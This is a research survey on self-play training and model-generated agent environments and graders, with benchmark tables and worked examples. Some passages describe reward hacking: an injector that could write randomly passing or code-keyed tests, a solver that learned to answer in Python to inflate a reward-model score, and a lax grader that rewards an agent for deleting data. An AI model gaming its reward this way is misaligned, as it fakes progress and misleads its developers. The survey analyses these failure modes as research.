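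The evidence for improvement over the starting model is stronger than the evidence for a lead over the baseline. Wei and colleagues put the standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 percent, and the gain of 10.4 points over the starting model is well beyond that. A lead of a few points over the baseline would be less certain, even if it lasted across checkpoints, because successive checkpoints of one training run aren't independent measurements. The result also covers only one model and 150 training steps, and longer runs became unstable and produced gibberish.

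Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than training on both injecting and repairing bugs. The injector has to find tests, break the code in a meaningful way and hide the damage, which is also useful practice. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the injector for bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code gave better results, and mixing removals with reversals of past changes to the project gave the best.

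Later papers have used the method as a baseline. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, the baseline gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds, then levelled off sooner than the new method. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model to check whether a bug the student failed to fix can be fixed at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, the student reached 32.0 percent, 2.8 points above self-play without a teacher.

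### How an injector could win without teaching anything

In chess or Go, players that keep improving against each other must get better at the game. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that an injector and solver have no such guarantee, because a sufficiently clever injector can earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing.

The injector's simplest strategy is to write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. No repair can change the odds, so the injector always gets its preferred solve rate. Banning randomness wouldn't be enough, because the test could decide whether to pass using a number computed from the text of the solver's code. The result would be the same every time for the same code but effectively random across different repairs, and the test could make an exception so that the original code always passed.

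Even with fixed tests, the injector could make the program fail at random and make the whole codebase so hard to read that the solver couldn't find the cause. Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before grading, which prevents random failures in those files, but in principle the injector could still put them in the test script it writes.

An injector with less freedom could instead reuse one kind of difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the injector can add digits whenever the solver improves. It could also chain several moderately hard tasks and require the solver to complete them all. The solve rate stays at the injector's target level, but the solver gets only a narrow range of problems.

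These strategies are theoretical, and a model that doesn't understand its own training set-up may never find them. Wei and colleagues recommend drawing tasks from large and varied real-world data, and not using self-play to improve a model's natural language without current human text. They also advise stopping before the injector drifts far from its original instructions. Stopping early limits how far self-play alone can take a model, although the method is meant as a first step towards superintelligent software agents.

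## Self-play with and without an outside source of answers

Absolute Zero gets its answers from the Python interpreter, and Self-play SWE-RL gets them from a project's own tests. Most subjects can't use either source, since running code won't settle a biology question and an algebra word problem doesn't come with tests. Other self-play methods get answers from proof checkers, documents, votes among the model's own answers, or judging models, and one adds a few human examples. The more a method relies on models' opinions instead of fixed rules, the more easily the source of answers can share the solver's mistakes.

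### Proof checkers

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Each task is a formal specification, which states mathematically which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, whereas a unit test checks one input.

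The loop starts from 274 specifications translated from existing problems and repeats four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checks them.
2. The original model trains on the accepted programs, with at most one per specification.
3. The proposer sees 12 earlier specifications, each with a difficulty label based on its solve rate, and writes new ones.
4. Verus discards new specifications that are not well formed, and the rest join the pool.

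The table shows the share of problems that a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters solved in one attempt. The MBPP and HumanEval problems are versions written for Verus.

| Training | The 274 starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier method that only prompts the model) | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Accepted programs for the starting problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
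| Accepted programs, with new specifications added | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| All programs, with new specifications added | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

For the last row, the researchers trained the model on every program, whether or not Verus had accepted it. This model did no better, or did worse, than one that had practised only on the starting problems, so the new specifications helped only when Verus checked the solutions.

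Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't find the proof. A group-relative rule such as GRPO would push the model away from such programs. Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted programs, so wrongly rejected ones are left out rather than penalized.

The check on new specifications is much weaker. Verus reads each one with a placeholder for the program that makes it skip the proof. A contradictory specification could pass, although Wilf and colleagues write that the check confirms logical consistency. If the conditions on the input contradict each other, no input is allowed, so every program meets the specification. The solver would succeed every time, and the loop would label the task easy.

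### Documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, took answers from web documents, so that a model could practise on subjects that no program can check. One model plays both roles:

1. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage.
2. As solver, it attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
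3. A fixed rule compares each attempt with the proposer's answer, and a match earns the solver a reward of 1.

If s is the solve rate, the proposer earns

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02).

SPICE's reward for a question is 1 when four of the eight attempts match the expected answer, 0.82 when two match, 0.37 when one matches and 0.04 when none or all do. Absolute Zero's reward is highest when only one attempt in eight succeeds, but a wrong expected answer can also produce that result. SPICE rewards such questions much less.

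When the proposer sees a passage that the solver can't, it can ask about things the solver doesn't know. Liu and colleagues argue that without documents the two roles know the same things, so the questions become simpler and more repetitive. They also argue that factual errors in the questions and answers compound as the model trains on them.

The answer still depends on how the model reads the passage. Suppose a passage correctly says that a fair ran from 2 to 6 March, and the proposer asks how many days it lasted and gives 4 as the answer, when it should be 5. SPICE counts a question as valid if it is correctly formatted and software can parse it, so this one would go into training. The passage may also be wrong.

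*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-play to search agents, models that look up information over several steps. It claims to match or exceed strong supervised baselines without any curated questions and answers.

### Votes among the model's own answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside source altogether. Two copies of the same model act as proposer and solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Training then rewards the solver for giving that answer. This is a self-consistency reward, a score for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question. The proposer earns

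1 − 2 × |s − ½| − a penalty for repeated questions,

where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.

Suppose the proposer asks the dates question, and five of the solver's eight answers are one day short. That wrong answer becomes the label, and the three correct answers earn nothing. The proposer earns 0.75, and would earn the maximum of 1 if only four answers agreed. The proposer therefore earns the most for questions on which the solver is least consistent, and on those questions the most common answer is less likely to be right.

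The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell during training. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, 79 percent of the labels in the first iteration matched the answers of a stronger model such as GPT-4, compared with 63 percent in the third. The stronger model may itself make more mistakes as the questions get harder. Huang, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the decline was a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

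In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues also use a vote, but only for arithmetic and algebra. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answers each question four times. As a control, they train the same model with a reward for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not it is correct.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Self-play with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
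| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

The vote clearly helped with multiplication. On linear equations, the format reward alone produced about 70 percent of the gain, and the test had only 100 questions. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues report each run's best test score during training.

Chen and colleagues publish an example of an error that a vote can miss. Asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the model rounded the result of the division, 3.69, down to 3 and answered 235. The correct answer is about 235.7. If most of the answers had dropped the fraction, the vote would have rewarded the mistake. They acknowledge that when a model keeps reaching the same wrong answer, nothing in the loop can correct it.

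### A few human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add human examples to R-Zero and call the result R-Few. The examples are a random 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web, so about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. R-Few uses them in two ways:

- The proposer sees between zero and five of them before it writes a question.
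- The solver trains on them alongside the generated questions, and they receive extra weight.

The solver trains only on questions of medium difficulty, with a solve rate between about 30 and 70 percent.

The labels for the generated questions still come from a vote. The human examples influence what the proposer asks and give the solver some reliable answers, but they don't correct wrong labels on the generated questions.

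### Judging models

Voting works only if separate answers to the same question can match exactly, which rarely happens with essays or advice. For these open-ended tasks, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model, which scores the quality of an answer. One model writes instructions as the proposer and responds to them as the solver. The solver is rewarded with the reward model's score, and the proposer is penalized by the average score.

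Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with self-play. They compared its responses with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, using GPT-4o as the judge. The self-play model won 40.6 percent of the comparisons, against 40.9 percent for a model they trained by RL on existing instructions. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time, because the rest would be ties and losses. When they applied self-play to the model already trained on existing instructions, its win rate rose to 43.1 percent.

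With the first reward model the researchers tried, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when that clearly didn't help. Its reward went up, but its score on AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark, didn't. If they had tracked only the reward, the training would have looked successful. The researchers then switched to a more reliable reward model and added a second score, for which the original model rates the clarity of the instruction and the quality of the response.

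They also note that the quality of the reward model's judgement limits how much the solver can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, try to raise this limit by training the judge as well. J-Zero has three steps:

1. The proposer learns to write tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores.
2. The solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most.
3. The judge trains on pairs of answers, one of which J-Zero assumes to be better because of how the models produced it.

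J-Zero ranks the solver's answer above the proposer's, because only the solver was trained to answer well. It also ranks an answer the models assemble from smaller subtasks above one the solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, compare the answers. It rated the solver's answer better in 87.9 percent of the first iteration's pairs and about 66 percent later on. The assembled answer won only 21.1 percent of its comparisons in the first iteration and fewer than half until the fourth, when its win rate rose to between 70 and 80 percent. So in the early iterations, most pairs with an assembled answer trained the judge to prefer the wrong answer.

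J-Zero kept improving for ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked at the second. On benchmarks with checkable answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.4 with J-Zero and 49.6 with R-Zero. It averaged 52.7 with J-Zero when the judge stayed fixed, so about two thirds of J-Zero's lead didn't depend on training the judge. The judge brings in outside information before the loop begins, because it starts as a reward model that its developers trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. The paper nonetheless describes its method as learning from "zero data".

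### How the methods compare

Yu and colleagues provide the widest comparison, using two Qwen3 models without instruction training and averaging scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. Other researchers trained the General-Reasoner model on all 232,000 WebInstruct examples.

| Method | Source of correct answers | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
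| No training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | Vote, plus about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | Vote, plus about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | Existing answers | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which has no outside source of answers, beat Absolute Zero at both sizes. Absolute Zero's answers are much more reliable, but it practises only on short Python programs, and none of the nine benchmarks tests coding. The relevance of the practice questions apparently mattered more than the reliability of the answers.

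It isn't clear whether SPICE or R-Few is better, because SPICE did slightly better with the smaller model and R-Few with the larger one. Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but copied the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from Liu and colleagues, and they report no error bars for the comparison. They also didn't test a solver trained only on the human examples, so it isn't clear how much of R-Few's gain came from self-play.

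The size of the gains also depends on how researchers test the untrained model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Yu and colleagues found that R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points, from 72.6 to 90.6. Chu and colleagues made the same comparison and found a gain of about 5 points, from 87.0 to 92.3. Models without instruction training often fail to present an answer in the form the test expects, and any kind of training can fix that. Chen and colleagues' format control also supports this explanation.

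### Can a model learn without outside data?

Zhao and colleagues conclude from Absolute Zero that general reasoning skills can emerge without human-curated data from the subject being tested, and they see the approach as a step towards superhuman reasoning. Kuba and colleagues describe self-play as a way for models to keep improving without additional data.

Wei and colleagues, who developed Self-play SWE-RL, disagree, arguing that such a loop can't teach a model anything beyond what it already knows and the fixed rules of its environment.

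A model can improve without outside answers. R-Zero improved the two models by 6.3 and 3.8 points, and Chen and colleagues' model got much better at multiplication. But these gains are compatible with Wei and colleagues' argument. The multiplication model was already right 79 percent of the time, so its most common answer was usually correct, and training made it give that answer more consistently. When the model's most common answer is wrong, a vote can't correct it. This would help explain why R-Zero stopped improving after two iterations in Chu and colleagues' tests.

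The argument that a loop can't go beyond its fixed rules is much weaker when those rules are rich, because a model can learn a lot from them without new data. The rules of chess fit on a page, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used them to reach superhuman play without human examples. Similarly, every proof that the proof checker Verus accepts follows from its rules, but a model may need a lot of practice to find it. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of new specifications per round from 1,000 to 32,000, the model's score on MBPP problems rose from 22.3 to 44.3 percent.

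However, a model cannot work out facts such as the date of a treaty by reasoning from the rules of Python. SPICE beat R-Zero by 2.4 to 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two tests that cover many academic subjects. Wei and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this, although R-Zero, which uses no documents, also improved on both tests.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-play stagnates when it stops supplying information that a learner with limited capacity can absorb. On this view, a proof that already follows from the rules can still be new to the model, so what matters is whether the loop keeps producing such material. The paper recommends actively seeking new information and expanding the model's capacity as training proceeds.

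### A correct answer to the wrong question

An outside source can determine the correct answer to a task even if the task wasn't worth setting or doesn't match what anyone wanted. The table separates checks on the answer from checks on the task.

| Method | Source of answers | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Proof checker | Model, starting from 274 translated problems |
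| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Model |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Project's own tests | Model, working on real codebases |
| SPICE | Documents, as the model reads them | Model, working from documents |
| R-Few | Mostly a vote | Model, guided by human examples |
| R-Zero | Vote | Model |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Vote, or the model's own tests | Model, given a topic |
| Language Self-Play | Reward model | Model |
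| J-Zero | Judge that trains alongside the model | Model |

As in the dates example, running a program shows what it returns but not whether it does what someone wanted. A proof checker has the same limit. In one of Wilf and colleagues' examples, a function finds the largest number in a list. Its specification requires that no number in the list be greater than the result, and that the result appear in the list. If the model left out the second condition, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would meet the specification, and Verus would prove it correct for every list. Wilf and colleagues claim only that a verified program meets its specification.

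In their loop, the specification is the whole task, so there is no separate request that it could fail to match. The solver learns to write programs that meet formal specifications but gets no practice in working out what a person meant. If a model translates an English request into a specification, it may misread the request, and a proof that the program meets the specification would not reveal the error.

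Without a source of sensible tasks, the proposer can also drift towards pointless ones. After 1,000 iterations of Language Self-Play, the proposer generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response noted that this might be impossible but gave a design anyway. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's score falls, so an impossible request can be rewarded as highly as a useful one that the solver can't yet handle.

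## Training environments and grading code written by models

The submarine request asked for nothing but text. An agent that books rooms or places orders also needs somewhere to do it, and in several recent pipelines a model writes the whole place. An agent environment holds four things:

- a starting state, such as a database of customers and orders;
- tools, which are functions that the agent calls to read or change that state;
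- a task, worded as a user might word it;
- a check on the final state, which decides the reward.

In Self-play SWE-RL, the project's developers had already written the software and the tests. In the pipelines below, a model writes all or nearly all of both, so a missing function can make a task impossible and a careless check can reward the wrong outcome.

### A thousand environments from a hundred website names

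Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, present a pipeline called Agent World Model. (They are a different team from the ones behind CURE and Code-A1.) The model doing the writing is GPT-5, and it works in this order:

1. Starting from 100 popular website names, it describes services that store and change data, such as a booking system for vets. Filters remove near-duplicates and cap the commonest categories, which leaves 1,000 services.
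2. For each service it writes ten tasks with concrete details, such as names and product numbers.
3. It designs a database that the ten tasks need, then fills it with sample records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs a table of orders with a status column.
4. It specifies the tools and writes the Python code behind them. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
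5. For each task it writes a verification function, which queries the database as it was before the agent started and as the agent left it, and returns the relevant changes. It also writes criteria for success and failure in plain English.

The pipeline runs the database, the records and the tool code as it goes. If something crashes, GPT-5 gets a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline accepts error rates of up to 10 percent in the database and the sample data, and keeps the best attempt if a component still fails after five tries. Running the code catches crashes but not a tool that runs and does the wrong thing, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

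The model fees came to about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly 6 cents a task at ten tasks per environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 a task.

The low price comes with low quality. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each inspected 100 of the environments and reported bugs in 74 and 83 percent of them, respectively. They judged 14.0 and 11.5 percent of the tasks to be blocked, meaning that no agent could finish them. In EnvScaler, a rival collection, about half of the tasks were blocked.

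Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in 526 of the environments. Each one never managed to solve 24 to 28 percent of the tasks. The researchers present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but a blocked task produces the same record as a very hard one. If the inspectors' estimates hold for the training tasks, blocked tasks could make up about half of the unsolved ones.

### Code evidence and a judging model

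When an attempt ends, the pipeline runs the verification function and gives its output to GPT-5, along with everything the agent did. GPT-5 then picks one of four verdicts. "Completed" earns 1, "partially completed" earns 0.1, and "agent error" and "environment error" earn 0.

Wang and colleagues use a judge because code alone is unreliable when the environment has faults. In one case, an agent tried to create a routine and the database looked the same before and after, so a strict check would have recorded a failure. The judge concluded from the tools' responses that the request had succeeded without needing a further change, and marked it as completed.

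In another case, the verification function caught a failure that the judge would probably have missed. A tool error led an agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, so the record of actions looked fine, but the function showed that the original event hadn't changed.

The researchers also trained models with each source of reward alone. The table shows the models' scores on BFCLv3, which tests whether models call functions correctly, and τ²-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers. Both benchmarks have their own graders.

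| Source of reward | BFCLv3: 4B | 8B | 14B | τ²-bench: 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Judge only | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Code only | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Judge with code evidence | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

(The column headings give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

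With only one source of reward, the trained model did no better than the untrained one in five of the six τ²-bench results. With the combined reward, it did better in all six. The tasks, tools and databases were the same throughout, so whether training helped depended only on the grader.

That result shows that the combined grader is better than its parts, but not how often it is right. To test reliability, Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 contradicted its own majority verdict at least once on 9.2 percent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0 percent, and an open Qwen model on 23.7 percent. These figures measure how often each judge agrees with itself, so a judge that misreads a task the same way five times gets a perfect score. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with people's.

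Such a misreading is plausible because GPT-5 writes the task, the sample data, the tools and the criteria, then gives the verdict. If it counts a hall booking from 2 to 6 March as four days, it will probably return "agent error" for an agent that correctly books five.

Graders written by people also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench, three widely used benchmarks, all needed revisions to correct earlier misjudgements. Those errors were found because many outside users ran the benchmarks and complained. A grader for one of 10,000 generated tasks will rarely get that much attention.

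### Where other pipelines get the right answer

Agent World Model has no reference solution, which is one reason blocked tasks get through. Four other pipelines each produce some kind of known answer before training starts.

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) generates the solution before the final wording of the task. A model writes the code for a set of tools from their descriptions and links two tools when the output of one could serve as an input to the other. Random walks along these links give sequences of tools, which the model merges and extends with reasoning steps, such as adding up prices. The model then drafts a task and fills in the arguments for each tool, and the pipeline runs the sequence. The final state of the database becomes the target, and the model rewrites the task to fit the change that took place. An agent earns 1 if its final state is identical to the target and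 0 otherwise.

Writing the task's wording last lets the model reword the task to match a sequence that contains a mistake. If the sequence books the hall for only four days, a rewritten task that asks for four days is sound. The error remains only if the rewrite still says "from 2 to 6 March".

In *ASTRA* (2026), from the research group Beike Language and Intelligence, a model writes a question, splits it into sub-questions and answers each one, using a source such as a collection of texts. For most sub-questions it then writes a tool, which the pipeline accepts if the tool's output contains the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model will write a tool that returns the wrong answer, and the check will pass. The policy may still learn something useful about choosing tools, since that hardly depends on whether the answer is correct.

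ASTRA's reward is the harmonic mean of the share of sub-questions solved and the number solved per tool call. An agent that solves three of four sub-questions in six calls scores 0.75 and 0.5, so its reward is 0.6.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites existing tasks to train agents that use a command line. The method first estimates the policy's solve rate on a task and picks the kind of rewrite that should bring it closest to 50 percent. For a task that the policy solves 90 percent of the time, it adds constraints, on the researchers' preset assumption that this will lower the rate to 65 percent. A model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software container together. The new task enters training only if its reference solution earns a reward of 1 on its tests.

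In *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a model first writes a "blueprint" of the solution, the data it needs and the conditions for success. The model then creates the data, including misleading records, and the pipeline calculates the correct answer by running the blueprint's steps on the finished data. A separate validation pass checks for other equally defensible answers.

In the running example, a purchasing manager asks whether "our APAC vendors" are "hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint filters the delivery log for metals suppliers in that region, finds 78 on-time deliveries out of 96, or 81.25 percent, and compares this with a 90 percent punctuality target. Running the steps on the data rules out arithmetic mistakes. But the manager mentions neither metals nor punctuality, and the data also contains an 85 percent target for how completely suppliers fill orders. An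 agent that counts all the region's vendors or checks the other target fails, even though some managers would accept its reading of the question. Only the validation pass protects against this.

This vagueness is meant to make tasks harder. Under a configuration that aimed for mid-to-hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 on 39 percent of AutoGym's tasks, compared with 21.5 percent of tasks written by human experts and 4 percent of Agent World Model's. Some of those failures may reflect disagreement about what the question meant.

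| Pipeline | Known answer before training | What admits a task | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | None | Database and tool code run, within error limits | GPT-5, with evidence from generated code |
| AutoForge | Final state after a model-written sequence of tool calls | Sequence runs, then a model rewrites the task to fit | Exact match with that state |
| *ASTRA* | Model-written answers to sub-questions | Model's quality scores, and tools that return the answers | Sub-questions solved and tool calls used |
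| *Envs-FORGE* | Model-written reference solution | Reference solution passes the generated tests | Generated tests |
| *AutoGym* | Model-written steps, run on the finished data | Validation pass by the pipeline, with repairs | Mostly programmatic checks from the blueprint |

Training in these environments raises scores on outside benchmarks. Training on only 100 of Wu and colleagues' environments raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 40.0 to 49.2 percent on one set of command-line tasks and from 73.4 to 77.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. ASTRA's full training, which also included supervised examples, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 49.6 to 64.3 percent on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3. The generated graders must therefore be right often enough for models to learn from them, as were the model-written unit tests in earlier datasets.

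### What a passing reference solution proves

Envs-FORGE requires a reference solution to earn full reward before it admits a task. This shows that the container starts, the files are where the tests look for them, and at least one sequence of actions satisfies the tests, so few blocked tasks can pass. The four methods that Wu and colleagues compared each built between 194 and 210 task folders to get 100 accepted ones, so about half were not accepted.

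The rule is also limited because the same model writes the solution and the tests in one go, so a pass shows only that they agree. In the earlier formula for accepted work, a was the share of correct attempts that the tests accept, and b was the share of wrong attempts that they accept. If the reference solution is correct, its passing is evidence about a but not about b, because tests that accept everything would also pass it.

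In an invented example modelled on the duplicate event above, the task is to add a session called "Budget Workshop" to the Spring Conference, which is event 12 in the database. The reference solution adds the session to event 12. The generated check counts the sessions called "Budget Workshop" before and after, and gives full reward if the count has gone up by one.

| Final state | Correct? | Reward |
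|---|---|---|
| Session added to event 12 (the reference solution) | Yes | 1 |
| New event, also called "Spring Conference", with the session in it | No | 1 |
| Session added to event 12, every other session deleted | No | 1 |
| Nothing changed | No | 0 |

The task would enter training, and an agent that deletes the rest of the programme would get the same reward as one that does the job. Checking the event's number would catch the duplicate, but to catch the deletions the grader would have to compare everything that should have stayed the same with the original.

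AutoForge's exact match rejects both wrong states because neither is identical to the target. But it may also reject correct work that leaves a harmless difference, such as a differently worded note in a free-text field. Exact matching therefore lowers both b and a, and which effect matters more depends on how many harmless differences the environment allows.

Two easy additions to the reference-solution check would give some evidence about b. One is to run the tests on the untouched environment, where they should fail. Self-play SWE-RL similarly requires that an injected bug break tests that passed before, but Wu and colleagues' published admission procedure has no such step. The other is to run the tests on deliberately damaged versions of the solution, like the altered copies in ZeroCoder's bonus. If the model writes the damaged versions, though, it will damage only the parts it has identified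 as important.

Neither addition helps with a shared misreading like the one in the dates example, because the solution and the tests would still agree.

### Websites whose tasks can't be done

Researchers can measure how often generated tasks are impossible more easily than how often their graders are wrong. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used a model to generate 500 small websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. Each task has an instruction and a completion constraint, which is a condition on the site's stored data that a program can test. They call a task feasible if a search finds a sequence of permitted actions that leaves the constraint satisfied.

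Only 48.6 percent of the tasks were feasible as generated. One site had the task "Buy a wireless mouse under $30 and place the order." Its pages looked normal, but the mouse cost $24.99 on the product list and $34.99 on its own page. No link led to the cart, and the "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the stored cart. The constraint required the order's status to be "placed", and no button on the site could set that status.

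The method then repairs the sites before training. Fixed rules check for broken links and invalid data, and four GPT-4 checkers check for problems with page structure, content, consistency between pages, and feasibility. The method fixes one defect at a time, in order of importance, and rechecks the affected parts. The share of feasible tasks was 90.7 percent after three rounds and 94.8 percent at the end. The average number of defects per site fell from 12.4 to 3.3. Only 53.2 percent of tasks were feasible with fixed rules alone, and 70.4 percent with a single GPT-4 checker.

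The search that measures feasibility also guides the repairs, so the repairs could have been fitted to that search. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second, independent search, which found 92.9 percent of a sample of tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves, and 91.7 percent worked. Finally, they labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 unrepaired sites. Their checkers found 87.2 percent of these, and 91.5 percent of the defects the checkers reported were real. This is a much more careful audit than most generated environments get.

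The researchers trained a model with fewer than 10 million parameters to operate the sites, then tested it on three existing benchmarks that have their own graders. For WebArena, they used 180 tasks that need only the text of a page.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites as generated | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
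| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points, so the gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++ are solid. On WebArena, repairing the sites made no clear difference until the researchers also rewarded progress. On held-out generated sites, the trained model succeeded 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent without the feasibility checker.

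In a further experiment, one type of defect at a time was put back into repaired sites. Odd content, such as placeholder text, was the most common defect in the original sites but did only modest harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but did the most harm. When a task is impossible, the policy fails every time, however well it behaves.

These checks show that the constraint can be satisfied in nearly all the repaired tasks. The repair method takes the constraint as given, so it doesn't check whether the constraint matches the instruction. In the mouse example, the method added a working button so that the order's status could become "placed". If the constraint had checked only that status, an order for a $60 keyboard would have satisfied it, and the task would still have counted as feasible. Careless constraints are easier to satisfy than precise ones, so the feasibility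 figure can't be used to detect them.

The same gap affects two of the study's other results. Zhang and colleagues report that, after repairs, most remaining failures are caused by the policy. Their procedure sorts failures by checking whether the constraint was reachable and whether the data stayed valid, so if the constraint is wrong and an agent misses it by following the instruction correctly, it records the failure as a planning or grounding error. They also find that the progress reward predicts final success far better than a judging model's score does. But the progress reward is compiled from the completion constraint, which also defines final success, so the two agree partly by construction.

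The best evidence that the constraints fit the instructions is that people's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9 percent before repair to 91.4 percent after it. People work from the instruction, so if the constraint decided whether they had succeeded, it usually accepts what a person would do. It could still accept many wrong attempts too. The study didn't test this by collecting attempts that a person considers wrong and counting how many earn the reward.

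### Generated environments behind released models

Developers of large models use the same approach but disclose less about it. According to Wang and colleagues, the report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, describes a pipeline that creates thousands of executable environments for general agents. Alibaba's Tongyi group, whose researchers also wrote *AutoForge*, has described a pipeline for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example transcripts rather than from a grader's rewards.

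Neither developer had released its pipeline or environments when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper. Wang and colleagues' own environments are public, so anyone can look for the bugs they report in about three quarters of them. Outsiders can't count the blocked tasks or read the graders in DeepSeek's environments.

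## What training does to an error that the checker shares

A faulty grader in a generated environment makes the same error throughout training. If it counts a hall booking from 2 to 6 March as four days, it keeps rewarding four-day bookings and the policy makes more of them, but the grader doesn't get any worse. When the labels come from the model itself, training also changes the check. An answer is rewarded for being common, and each update makes it more common, so the next check favours it more strongly.

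### A wrong vote over five rounds

Suppose a model practises on the question of how many days there are from 2 to 6 March, counting both. The right answer is 5, but the model says 4 in 55 percent of its attempts. In each round it answers 15 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the update doubles the odds of that answer. The table follows this question when 4 wins every vote. It also follows a second question, on which the model starts out wrong 45 percent of the time and the right answer wins every vote. (All these numbers are invented, including the doubling.)

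| Round | First question: wrong answers | First question: chance that the vote picks the wrong answer | Second question: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| 2 | 71% | 96% | 29% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.9% | 17% |
| 4 | 91% | Almost 100% | 9% |
| 5 | 95% | Almost 100% | 5% |

In round 1, a vote on the first question still has a 35 percent chance of picking the right answer. By round 3 that chance is almost zero. Agreement among the answers rises on both questions, so a developer who tracked only agreement would see the same progress on each.

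The penalty for a correct answer also grows as wrong answers become more common. Under the group-relative rule, its advantage is about −1.1 when eight of the 15 answers are wrong and about −3.7 when 14 are. Once all 15 give the same wrong answer, the updates stop and the error remains.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a vote can fail. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a sample of answers votes against the model's most common one. Then

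chance of a wrong label = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

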